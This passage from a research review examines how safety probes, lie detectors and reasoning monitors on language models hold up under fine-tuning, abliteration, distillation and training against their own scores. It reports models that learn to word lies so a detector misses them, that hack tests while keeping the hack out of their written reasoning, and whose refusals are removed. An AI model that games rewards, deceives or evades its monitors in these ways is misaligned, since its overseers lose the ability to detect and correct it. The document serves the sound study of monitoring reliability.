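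An auditor who reads only the template position might make a different mistake. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and the fault lies in how it gets from that distinction to a refusal. But with the old cut-off, the probe misses many harmful requests, so the auditor might conclude that the model has forgotten what harm is and try to teach it again. The probe's only failure as a detector of harmful requests is its threshold, which a new cut-off would fix. The auditor can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether the model has forgotten the distinction or fails to act on it.

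Retention at the template is a good measure of how much refusal has weakened among fine-tunes of the same model, but it works less well for comparing fine-tunes of different models. The Qwen3-32B fine-tunes that weakened refusal raised compliance by 11 to 20 points and kept 0.57 to 0.76 of the original separation. Five fine-tunes of Gemma-3-12B raised compliance by at most 8 points but kept only 0.42 to 0.50. An auditor who used retention to compare any of these Qwen models with any of these Gemma models would rank them in the wrong order, concluding that the Qwen model's refusal had weakened less.

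### How a probe can survive a rotation

The request probe survived even though the activations moved. Where refusal weakened, a request's activations at its last token moved by a median of 54% of the distance between the original averages for harmful and harmless requests. But a linear probe's score changes only when activations move along the direction of its weights, w. If all requests move equally along w, the probe's threshold fails. The ranking gets worse when the harmful and harmless groups move closer together along w, or when the requests within each group become more spread out along it.

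Tsatsos (2026) measured one such movement in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, starting with four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Tsatsos fitted a probe for harmful requests on each base model and applied it unchanged to two successors. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was a distilled reasoning model, made by fine-tuning the base model on text that a stronger model had written.

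In each model, the difference between the average activations for unsafe and safe prompts defines a direction. Tsatsos found that this direction turned by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors. Suppose the old probe reads along the original direction, the new direction is at an angle θ to it, and the two groups of activations form round clouds of equal width. The probe then picks up only the part of the difference that lies along its own direction, which is cos θ times the full separation.

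| Angle θ | Share of separation kept | Effect on the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 17° | 96% | almost none |
| 35° | 82% | modest loss |
| 90° | 0% | decoupling |
| 120° | −50% | inversion |

An 18% loss of separation lowers AUROC only slightly. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81. Multiplying by cos 35° gives a d′ of 1.48, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85.

The measured losses were smaller still. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, the base models' probes had AUROC values of 0.88 to 0.93. On the successors, these values changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The successors separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better than their base models did, which seems to have helped. The old probes also kept 88% to 98% of the available separation in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted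 from the angle alone, and this seems to have helped too. Part of the rotation may lie in directions that don't affect the probes' readings, though Tsatsos treats this as an exploratory finding from only four model families.

A large angle isn't a warning sign in itself either, because distillation turned directions unrelated to safety by comparable amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these comparison directions from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How".

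The cut-offs were much less reliable than the rankings, even before the model changed. A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in the base models caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection, OR-Bench. At their default cut-off, the probes also raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Both are failures across inputs, since the model stayed the same. Applying the same probes to the distilled models raised the false alarm rate to between 38% and 68%, although AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042. That increase looks like a threshold failure caused by the intervention.

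A probe might also transfer well because it partly responds to alarming words. It would then probably keep working as long as the words stayed the same, whatever happened to the model's safety. Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text of the prompts alone. It scored 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes, but on OR-Bench it scored 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes. The study shows that detection can survive a change of model, but it provides no evidence about conduct because it didn't measure whether any of the models refused harmful requests.

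### When the training data are harmful

A harsher intervention gives a similar result. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six chat models on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. With 100 examples, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to at most 6%. The researchers fitted probes to the original models, then applied them unchanged to the retrained models at four depths in each, with three training runs per model.

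In these 72 combinations, the AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so the probes still ranked requests better than chance, and often very well. But at the old cut-off, accuracy was at most 60% (guessing would give 50%) in 49 of the 72. Accuracy tended to be lower the further the scores had moved from their old values (rank correlation −0.80). This is mainly threshold failure, with some loss of ranking in the worst cases.

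Lee and colleagues tried to repair the cut-off using only harmless prompts, setting it so that 5% of them would trigger an alarm. On new prompts to the Llama model, this raised the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless requests from 60% to 71%. The repair was partial, made some combinations worse, and did nothing to restore refusal.

Probes fitted to three base models that had never received safety training separated the same harmful and harmless prompts with AUROC values of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the corresponding chat models. The ability to distinguish these prompts therefore comes mostly from pretraining. A high AUROC after fine-tuning shows that the model has kept this ability, but gives little evidence about whether its later refusal training is intact.

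Threshold failure doesn't depend on the probe being linear. When Shire and Kim repeated their test with a small neural network as the probe, model updates changed the AUROC by at most 0.008, and resetting the threshold brought the false-alarm rate to between half and twice its target in all nine cases. The type of update seems to matter, though. In 2,520 tests on two models, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* found that storing a model's numbers at lower precision barely affected frozen safety probes, whereas fine-tuning often degraded them.

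This evidence does not cover reinforcement learning. Tsatsos looked at some models trained this way but left them out because their activations had hardly changed. Other models may change more. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during GRPO training on a coding task, and a refit probe's score fell to 0.792. But that probe did not read a safety property, so the result shows only that GRPO can make a frozen probe less accurate.

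### Safety scores validated on a few kinds of change

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses activations to score a whole model's safety. It runs the model through ordinary conversations, jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around the model's refusals) and the same attempts with an ideal refusal inserted as the reply. It records the activations just before each reply and tracks how they change over the conversation. The score depends on how much these changes differ between the three kinds of conversation, and a larger difference generally counts as safer.

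Lin and colleagues first validated the score on more than 40 released models. Its ranking of them agreed well with one based on over 7,000 conventional safety tests, though the agreement weakened slightly as they added models. They also used DPO to train one base model towards safe answers, and then towards harmful ones by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Both times, the separation tracked the direction in which the model's behaviour changed, and it often moved a few training steps before the refusal rate did.

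The second test varies the intervention only by swapping the answers. This reverses the training signal, so the score and the conduct naturally reverse together, much as they did under weaker and stronger versions of method A in the previous section. The test doesn't cover training that changes one without the other. N-GLARE might well detect the effects of harmless fine-tuning, because it reads activations just before the reply, where Cao and colleagues found that the probe followed refusal, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

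Evidence from a wider range of changes is less favourable. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes AMS, a scanner from Google for finding models whose safety training someone has removed or altered. AMS runs 16 pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts through a model and measures the separation between the harmful and harmless ones, using the same formula as d′. It computes a new direction for each model, so it resembles a refit probe. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5.

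Messenger tested 14 models, including "abliterated" ones, which had the direction associated with refusal removed. AMS put 10 of the 14 (71%) in the right category, using cut-offs set on the other 13 models each time. Greater separation went with less compliance on 20 harmful requests, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.55), and the rank correlation (−0.42) could easily be due to chance. The table shows six of the models.

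| Model | Separation | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.69 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" fine-tune of the Llama chat model | 5.45 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9b, chat | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9b, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |

AMS flags the abliterated Llama model, whose separation fell below the pass mark. It passes the abliterated Gemma model, in which compliance rose from 5% to 100% while the separation hardly changed. The same happened with DarkIdol, and scanning other layers didn't detect either modification. For these two modifications the score doesn't track behavior, so no cut-off could reliably distinguish the modified models from the originals.

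AMS's second check compares the model's direction with that of a trusted original and requires a cosine above 0.8. Messenger reports that this check catches the abliterated Gemma model. But the model's average cosine across its layers was 0.84, which is above the limit, so the result depends on which layers the check uses. A cosine of 0.84 corresponds to an angle of about 33°, within the range Tsatsos measured for ordinary distillation. The two studies calculated their angles somewhat differently, but the similarity suggests that an angle of this size can't distinguish sabotage from routine training. DarkIdol also kept its original direction, and Messenger concludes that neither check can detect it.

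The table also contains a possible inversion. DarkIdol descends from the Llama base model by way of the chat model. From the base model to DarkIdol, the separation rose from 0.69 to 5.45, which counts as a large improvement in safety under AMS, while compliance with harmful requests rose from 75% to 97%. The evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two separations overlap slightly and compliance differs by only four or five answers out of 20. The base model had also never learned to follow instructions, so some of its failures to comply may not have been refusals. The evidence for decoupling is much stronger, because the Gemma model went from refusing almost everything to refusing nothing while its score barely changed.

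## What happens when a probe's score becomes part of the training

The probes in the previous section did not influence the training they monitored. A developer who trusts a probe might also train the model to lower the probe's score. The score then becomes a target, as in Goodhart's law, but how badly this damages the probe depends on how the score is used in training.

The developer can add the probe's score to the training loss. The training algorithm then works backwards from the score, through the probe, to the model's activations and weights, and changes the weights to lower the score. These changes can lower the score by altering the activations, even if the model's answers stay the same.

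Alternatively, the developer can use a detector to grade finished answers and train the model on the grades, without passing a gradient through the detector. In reinforcement learning, a grade only determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of an answer the model has already written. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a research review, reports an argument by Taufeeque and colleagues that standard methods of this kind therefore put no direct pressure on a model to manipulate its activations. They can still put pressure on its wording, because some wordings get better grades than others.

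### Training through the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments in which a probe's score was part of the loss. The researchers started with two chat models that comply with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, whose developer never trained it to refuse, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. At each training step, the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. A probe then scored every token of the answers, with positive scores meaning "harmful". For a single probe, the loss was

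average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × (KL penalty),

where z is the probe's score. A token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum behind the average, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. The KL penalty keeps the model's output on ordinary instructions close to that of the original model. The researchers provided no examples of refusals, so only the probe pushed the model towards safety.

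This loss has an easy solution that leaves the model just as harmful. A linear probe's score is w · h + b, so for every token that scores above −1, the loss falls fastest when the activations h move in the same direction, −w. Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. If training shifts all activations so that every score drops by 3, the averages become −1 and −5, and the loss falls almost to zero. The model can still give the same answers if its later layers compensate for the shift.

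Something close to this happened when the researchers kept the probe frozen. The probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 in every run. (They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how much usable help an answer gives with a harmful request.) The activations for harmful and harmless answers both moved across the probe's cut-off until the probe flagged nothing, although the two groups were still easy to separate. Within each trained model, this is a threshold failure. Harmfulness did fall somewhat, so it isn't an inversion, but a developer who relied on the loss would have thought the problem was solved.

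The researchers then tried updating the probe after each change to the model, by training it further on the changed model's activations for the same labelled texts. Shifting all activations uniformly no longer helps the model much, because the activations for the labelled texts shift too, and the probe's cut-off moves with them. To get a lower score, the model has to write answers whose activations resemble those of the harmless texts.

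The table shows harmfulness on 40 held-out requests and the AUROC of a new linear probe fitted to each finished model. The group of 16 consists of non-linear probes at the same layer and flags a token if any of them does.

| | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Mistral, refit AUROC | Llama, refit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
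| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Updated group of 16 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Discarding the old probe and fitting a new one at every step worked about as well as updating it, so the result depended on keeping the probe current with the model. The probes' weights rotated by up to about 90° during training, far more than the angles Tsatsos measured, though Tsatsos compared differences between average activations rather than the weights of fitted probes.

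The same method made a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, more honest. Here the researchers trained the probes on examples of a model lying on instruction. They measured honesty with 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to plain questions. The share of answers that didn't contradict the model's stated belief rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. When asked for a forceful article proving that the Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model wrote one that included invented whistleblowers, whereas a trained model objected that the animal was real.

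### Safer models that hardly ever refuse

The models trained with updated probes became much less harmful without learning to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their answers to harmful requests. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a particularly tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. A large share, especially from Mistral, was broken text. When asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews, the Llama model began a numbered list and then kept counting.

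Counting refusals would not show that these models have become less harmful. Their refusal rate is close to zero both before and after training, while their harmfulness falls from 0.76 to as little as 0.05. A low refusal rate is a reasonable warning sign in an ordinary chat model, but under this intervention it does not indicate harm.

The loss requires only that activations fall on the harmless side of the probe, and garbled text can meet that requirement as well as a sensible answer can. The usual tests of ability didn't reveal the problem. The researchers selected only versions of each model that had kept at least 95% of its original performance on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but these versions still produced broken text in response to harmful requests. In the honesty experiment, however, the answers remained coherent.

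How robust the new safety is depends on what someone does to the model next. Abliteration, which targets refusal, raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama chat model from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the harmfulness of the models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations had the opposite result, raising the harmfulness of a model trained with the updated group of probes from 0.09 to 0.83 and that of the standard chat model only from 0.11 to 0.12. A developer who had tried only abliteration would have chosen the probe-trained model as more robust, then lost nearly all of its safety by fine-tuning it on harmless conversations.

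The probe-trained models also held up well against two standard jailbreaks. In one, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as an offer of a step-by-step guide. Under this attack, harmfulness reached 0.59 in the standard Llama chat model but only 0.07 in the model trained with the updated group of probes. However, neither attack targeted the probes, and earlier research has shown that attacks optimised against defences that read activations can get around them.

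### What the refit probes establish

The refit AUROC values in the table are the main evidence for the paper's claim that developers can train on a probe and still monitor the model afterwards. They show that the information survived, but the researchers calculated them on texts from a labelled dataset, not on answers the trained models wrote. Models mostly learn to tell such texts apart in pretraining, as the previous section showed, so a refit probe could have a high AUROC and still miss a model's own harmful answers.

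The honesty results have a similar limitation. In the trained models, a new probe still separates instructed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as in the original model. On the MASK prompts, where the researchers measured the gain in honesty, such a probe reaches only 0.73 in the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 in the trained ones. Training reduced the probe's accuracy on these prompts only slightly, but it was already mediocre at detecting those lies before training.

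The paper also shows a new probe's token-by-token scores for one of the harmless recipes, with the highest scores on the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe may partly be responding to alarming words, as Tsatsos's probes might have done.

### Letting a detector grade the answers

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a less direct use of a probe. In their scenario, a developer's ordinary labellers can't recognise a model's lies and tend to prefer them because they sound better. Experts can recognise the lies, but hiring them to check every answer would cost too much, so the developer uses a lie detector to decide which answers the experts see.

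To simulate this, Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 conversations called DolusChat. In each one, a user asks an assistant about some background facts, including something the assistant has a reason to hide. The dataset supplies both a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a smartphone app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and when the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

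The detector was a linear probe on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fitted to 5% of the conversations. Simulated labellers then assigned a reward of 2 to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie that it caught. The rewards determined how often the labellers preferred the lie to the truth:

P(lie preferred) = e^R(lie) / (e^R(lie) + e^R(truth)).

The formula gives 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one. (Cundy and Gleave's paper states the second figure as 5%, but a follow-up study uses 12%.) Cundy and Gleave trained some models on these preferences with DPO. For others, they trained a reward model to predict the preferences and then used its scores as the reward in GRPO. The detector played no further part in training.

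The table shows three of the resulting models, each tested on 100 prompts. The original model lied in 22% of its answers.

| Training method | Lies in the dataset that the detector caught | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

When the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the dataset, GRPO generally produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. With DPO, the lying rate rose only gradually as the detector got worse, and it stayed below 25% for detectors of realistic quality.

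The 93% model evades the detector through its wording. For their main results, Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations as that model processed the text, so the trained model could affect the scores only through what it wrote. One conversation concerns a museum exhibit about a company's environmental record, which the assistant has made up. When a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the record, the dataset's deceptive answer is a plain yes, which the detector gives a lie probability above 0.9999. A model trained with GRPO answered that the company's goals were part of its verified strategy and that no independent verification was required. This is also false, but the detector gave it a lie probability of 0.0006.

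The detector's flag rate has probably inverted as a measure of how often a model lies. If the detector caught the original model's lies at its usual rate of 57%, it would have flagged roughly one in eight of that model's answers. It flags almost none of the trained model's answers, although 93% of them are lies, up from 22% in the original model. A developer who used the flag rate to pick the more honest model would choose the one that lies more than four times as often.

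The probe's ranking of individual answers remained more reliable than its flag rate. Many of the trained model's lies scored well above truthful answers but below the old cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch many of them but also raise more false alarms. The inversion between the models is therefore at least partly due to the old cut-off being too high for the trained model.

### When lying pays

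The rewards make it possible to work out when a model benefits from lying. Suppose a model lies indiscriminately and the detector catches a share t of its lies. Its average reward for lying is

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t.

Telling the truth earns 1, while lying earns an average of 2 − 3t, where t is the fraction of lies the detector catches. Lying earns more only if t < 1/3, so a detector that catches more than a third of lies should be enough to make honesty the better policy. The detector behind the 93% model caught 57%, which gives indiscriminate lying an average reward of 0.29.

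The calculation fails because the model can lie selectively. The 57% is the share of the dataset's lies that the detector catches, but the calculation should use the share of the model's own lies that it would catch. If the model finds a style of lying that the detector nearly always misses, t is close to zero for those lies and each one earns almost 2.

GRPO makes such a style easy to find because the model tries out its own answers. In these experiments it wrote eight answers to each prompt. Suppose five are truthful, two are lies the detector would catch, and one is a lie it would miss. If the reward model reproduces the labellers' rewards exactly, the average reward is 0.625. The truthful answers are 0.375 above it, but the missed lie is 1.375 above it, so training reinforces the missed lie most strongly. Later the caught lies may disappear, leaving seven truthful answers and one missed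 lie. The average is then 1.125, which is more than a truthful answer earns, so from then on training makes truthful answers less likely.

DPO trains on one truthful and one deceptive answer to each prompt, both written in advance by other models, so the model can't try out different wordings to find which would get a lie past the detector. Cundy and Gleave suggest that it mostly learns how often the labellers preferred lies overall. A model that lied at that rate would lie in a fraction 0.73 − 0.61t of its answers, where t is the fraction of lies the detector catches. For a detector that catches 82%, this gives 23%, while the DPO model in the table lied in 15%.

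A better detector makes missed lies scarcer in the training data, though it doesn't change the reward for each one. In the 58,500 conversations used for preference training, labellers miss about 25,000 lies with a detector that catches 57% of them, but only about 2,900 with one that catches 95%. The reward model then has few examples from which to learn what missed lies have in common. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact rewards to learn from, GRPO needed a more sensitive detector before it produced an honest model. They doubt that scarcity is the whole explanation, though. In those runs, as the detector's catch rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the reward model recognised rose from 35% to 55%, while the trained model's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%.

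The KL penalty also had a large effect. GRPO subtracts β × D from the reward, where D measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of a reference model. Suppose the reference model tells the truth. Switching to lies that the detector misses raises the reward by 1 but adds a penalty of β × D, so it increases the total reward only if D is less than 1/β. That limit is 2 when β = 0.5 and 20 when β = 0.05. This is a simplification, but it fits the results. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of the answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the rate of lying approached zero as β increased. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less, and with DPO it made no clear difference.

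The penalty works this way only because the reference model is fairly honest. If the reference model were deceptive, the penalty would likewise keep its successor deceptive.

### The same method on larger models

Larger models might make this method safer or more dangerous. Their activations separate lies from truthful answers more cleanly, which improves the detector, but their reward models also learn more from the same data and could represent the detector's blind spots more accurately. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. It used a close relative of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model.

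With a detector that caught 99% of the dataset's lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. This decline with size was robust only for detectors that caught at least 80% of the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as undetected if it scored below a fixed cut-off of 0.999, whatever cut-off they had used for labelling, so these figures are better for comparing models than for describing how a particular monitor would perform.

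The improvement comes partly from better detectors and partly from the larger reference models, which lied less to begin with. With detectors that caught at most 80% of lies, larger reward models more strongly preferred undetected lies over honest answers, which should have made the final models worse. But the KL penalty kept the final models close to the reference models. In a regression, the reference model's rate of undetected lies and the reward model's preference for such lies had effects of comparable size in 12 of 14 sets of experiments. Scale may therefore not help if the larger reference model is itself deceptive.

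Hollinsworth and colleagues also refitted the detector on the trained models' own activations. The rates of undetected deception changed no more than they varied between repeated runs. This is consistent with the models evading the detector through their wording, since a refitted detector would be expected to catch at least some of the lies if the models had only rearranged their activations.

Detectors raised more false alarms when applied to data unlike their training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues report in a summary of the study that, with the cut-off set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Detectors trained on other datasets and applied to DolusChat flagged 3.7% to 14% of the honest answers for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. They still caught lies, and the trained models were about as honest, but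 a developer would have to pay experts to check up to two-thirds of the honest answers. In another test, a detector fitted to text by other models flagged more than half of the honest answers in an 8-billion-parameter model's own style. These failures came from a change in inputs rather than in intervention, but reinforcement learning produces this same kind of new input, because the model writes the text itself.

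The lies in DolusChat are also easier to check than many real ones, since each contradicts something written earlier in the conversation. A monitor that read only the text could catch them. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test lies about hidden information, for which a probe would be more useful. They also ran few experiments on the largest model.

### When avoiding the probe did more damage

One small experiment found that a probe held up better when its score was used in training than when it was left out, the opposite of what we would expect if training on the score ruined the probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used DPO to train a model with 1 billion parameters to reply less abusively to toxic comments. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and a scorer picked the least toxic as the preferred answer and the most toxic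 as the rejected one. The scorer was an ordinary text classifier, a single probe, or the average of ten probes.

| Scorer | Toxic replies after training | Refit AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time. Training with each of the three scorers roughly halved that rate or came fairly close, but a new probe worked much worse on the model trained with the text classifier, even though that training had used no probe. The order was the same for probes that Wehner and Fritz had fitted earlier and kept out of training, with AUROC values of 0.866, 0.938 and 0.994.

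They suggest that a model trained on a probe's preferences has to distinguish high-scoring replies from low-scoring ones, which favors preserving the features the probe reads. A text classifier's preferences may depend on other features. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The evidence is too weak to support a general rule. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 comments, and the three trained models gave 11, 14 and 15 toxic replies. With only 11 positives, an AUROC of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.09. If they calculated the AUROC on samples of this size, the difference between 0.770 and 0.926 could easily be due to chance.

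The labels may also have favoured the probes. The text classifier that selected the preferred replies also supplied the toxicity labels for fitting probes. Training on its selections tends to leave replies that are hard for it to classify, so its labels for those may be wrong more often. A probe fitted to such labels could look worse even if the model's activations still carried all the information about toxicity. Checking this would require labels from people or from a classifier not used in the training.

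Wehner and Fritz also put a probe in the loss, penalising a frozen probe's score while fine-tuning the model on toxic comments. Fine-tuning without the penalty raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38%. Adding the penalty lowered that only to 35%, a difference of three replies. The frozen probe's AUROC was 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it, while a refit probe reached 0.973. They think the scores mostly moved down together and that a new cut-off would restore much of the old accuracy, which agrees with the frozen-probe results on harmfulness.

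### Should developers train on interpretability signals at all?

Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* has become the standard reference for the view that developers should never train a model on what interpretability tools find inside it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* summarises the concern that a model may learn to evade auditors' tools without behaving any better. This happened in the frozen-probe runs, where the probe's score became perfect while the model kept helping with harmful requests.

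In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda (2026) describes the strongest form of the worry about training on probe scores as the loss of interpretability as a test set. If nobody has trained a model to produce a low probe score, a low score is some evidence that the model is safe. After such training, a low score could mean that the model has improved or that it has learned to avoid the probe, so it is weaker evidence of safety even if the training worked.

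Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doesn't know whether training on internal signals would be good for safety on balance, but argues that researchers should find out. All training optimises some proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers may optimise a model's behaviour but not its written reasoning, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but not on internals. Using internals might also let developers train for things that are hard to specify from outside, such as whether a model acted well only because it recognised a test.

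A second argument is that the pressure on a probe depends on what else the model could do to lower the loss, since training tends to find the easiest way. The pressure is strong when evading the probe is the only way to do well. But if behaving as intended is nearly as easy, the probe only has to be slightly harder to evade than the intended behaviour is to learn. Nanda also questions how much would be lost if training made a probe unreliable, because no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough for an audit to rely on it heavily.

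One reader replied that this misses the reason for treating internals differently. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the internals, but one who trains on the internals has no deeper level left to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools. If training breaks linear probes, non-linear ones might still work, and if it breaks the probe for one concept, probes for others might survive. Linear probes worked when refit after training on 16 non-linear ones, which supports this a little, though all the probes had learned from the same labelled texts and so could share the same blind spots.

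Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep retraining than about frozen ones. After a model has been trained on a frozen probe's score, an auditor can probably fit a new probe. If the developer refits the probe every hundred steps, evading any particular probe no longer helps the model, and training might produce activations that no probe can read. Nanda adds that retraining would, unfortunately, also make the method more effective.

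The experiments on harmfulness tested this a few months later. As Nanda expected, new probes worked after training on frozen ones, and retraining was what made the method effective. The activations mostly stayed readable, but there were small signs of the feared loss in the runs closest to Nanda's description, in which the researchers fitted new probes from scratch at every step. Some of the later layers became harder to read, and the best refit AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the group of 16. In the discussion under the post, Nanda predicted that repeated retraining would eventually make a model impossible to probe. Those runs lasted at most 50 steps, which is too few to tell.

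## When a model's written reasoning stops reflecting what it does

Developers also monitor what a model writes before it answers, and many treat mentions of misconduct there as a sign of misconduct. They look for reward hacking, among other things, in which a model earns its reward in training without doing the task as intended. A model asked to repair a program might alter its tests, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Here the safety property is how often the model hacks, and the proxy is how often its reasoning mentions hacking. Like a probe's score, this proxy can become part of training, sometimes by accident.

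### Why reasoning reveals misconduct at all

When developers reward only results, two attempts that hack in the same way earn the same reward, whether or not the reasoning mentions the hack. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to mention the hack or hide it.

Models also use their written reasoning to compute. A model has a fixed number of layers for each token, so a calculation that needs more steps than this has to pass through the written text. A hack that takes planning, such as working out which inputs the tests will use, is therefore hard to carry out without writing about it. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes evidence for this from eleven models given hints about the answers to questions. The models readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones, but when a hint required real computation, they had to write that computation out. Written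 reasoning is the best proxy in cases like these, because the written plan helps cause the conduct. A simple hack needs no plan, so a model can carry it out without mentioning it in its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, also reports low "controllability" across leading reasoning models, meaning that they are poor at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Such models would presumably also struggle to keep a plan out of it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring the reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warn that this misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. They ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

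### What a penalty on the reasoning changes

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task with a reward of 1 for passing the tests. Two attempts are honest and fail. The other two pass by hacking the tests, but the model mentions this in its reasoning for only one of them. The table compares each reward with the group's average, as GRPO does, with and without a penalty of 1 for mentioning a hack.

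| Attempt | Reward for results only | Against the average | Reward with the penalty | Against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails (two attempts) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Hack, mentioned | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Hack, not mentioned | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.75 |

Without the penalty, training reinforces hacks equally whether or not the reasoning mentions them, so hacking and mentions of hacking rise together. The rise in hacking is bad for safety, but the proxy tracks it correctly. With the penalty, training reinforces only hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention, so hacking can rise while mentions fall.

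The penalty would work as intended if the model never hacked silently. Hacking would then earn no more than an honest failure, and only an honest success could beat the average. As with the lie detector in the previous section, the outcome depends on whether any of the model's own attempts escape the penalty.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored it for signs of cheating. The monitor was far more effective when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A small amount of this training helped, but after more of it the model still cheated at a significant rate and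 its reasoning no longer revealed that it intended to.

### The Gemini 4 Argon run

A similar result came from an accident at Google. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and not part of any production model. The results in the table come from the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

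| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up by 26% (relative) |
| Frequency of hacking-related words | down by 61% (relative) |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

This is an inversion in the strict sense because hacking-related words became much rarer while signs of hacking became more common, and lower is better for both. If hacking had stayed level, the two measures would have decoupled, and if it had fallen by 10%, the word count would have overstated a real improvement. Google could detect the inversion only because it also checked the solutions for hacking, independently of the reasoning.

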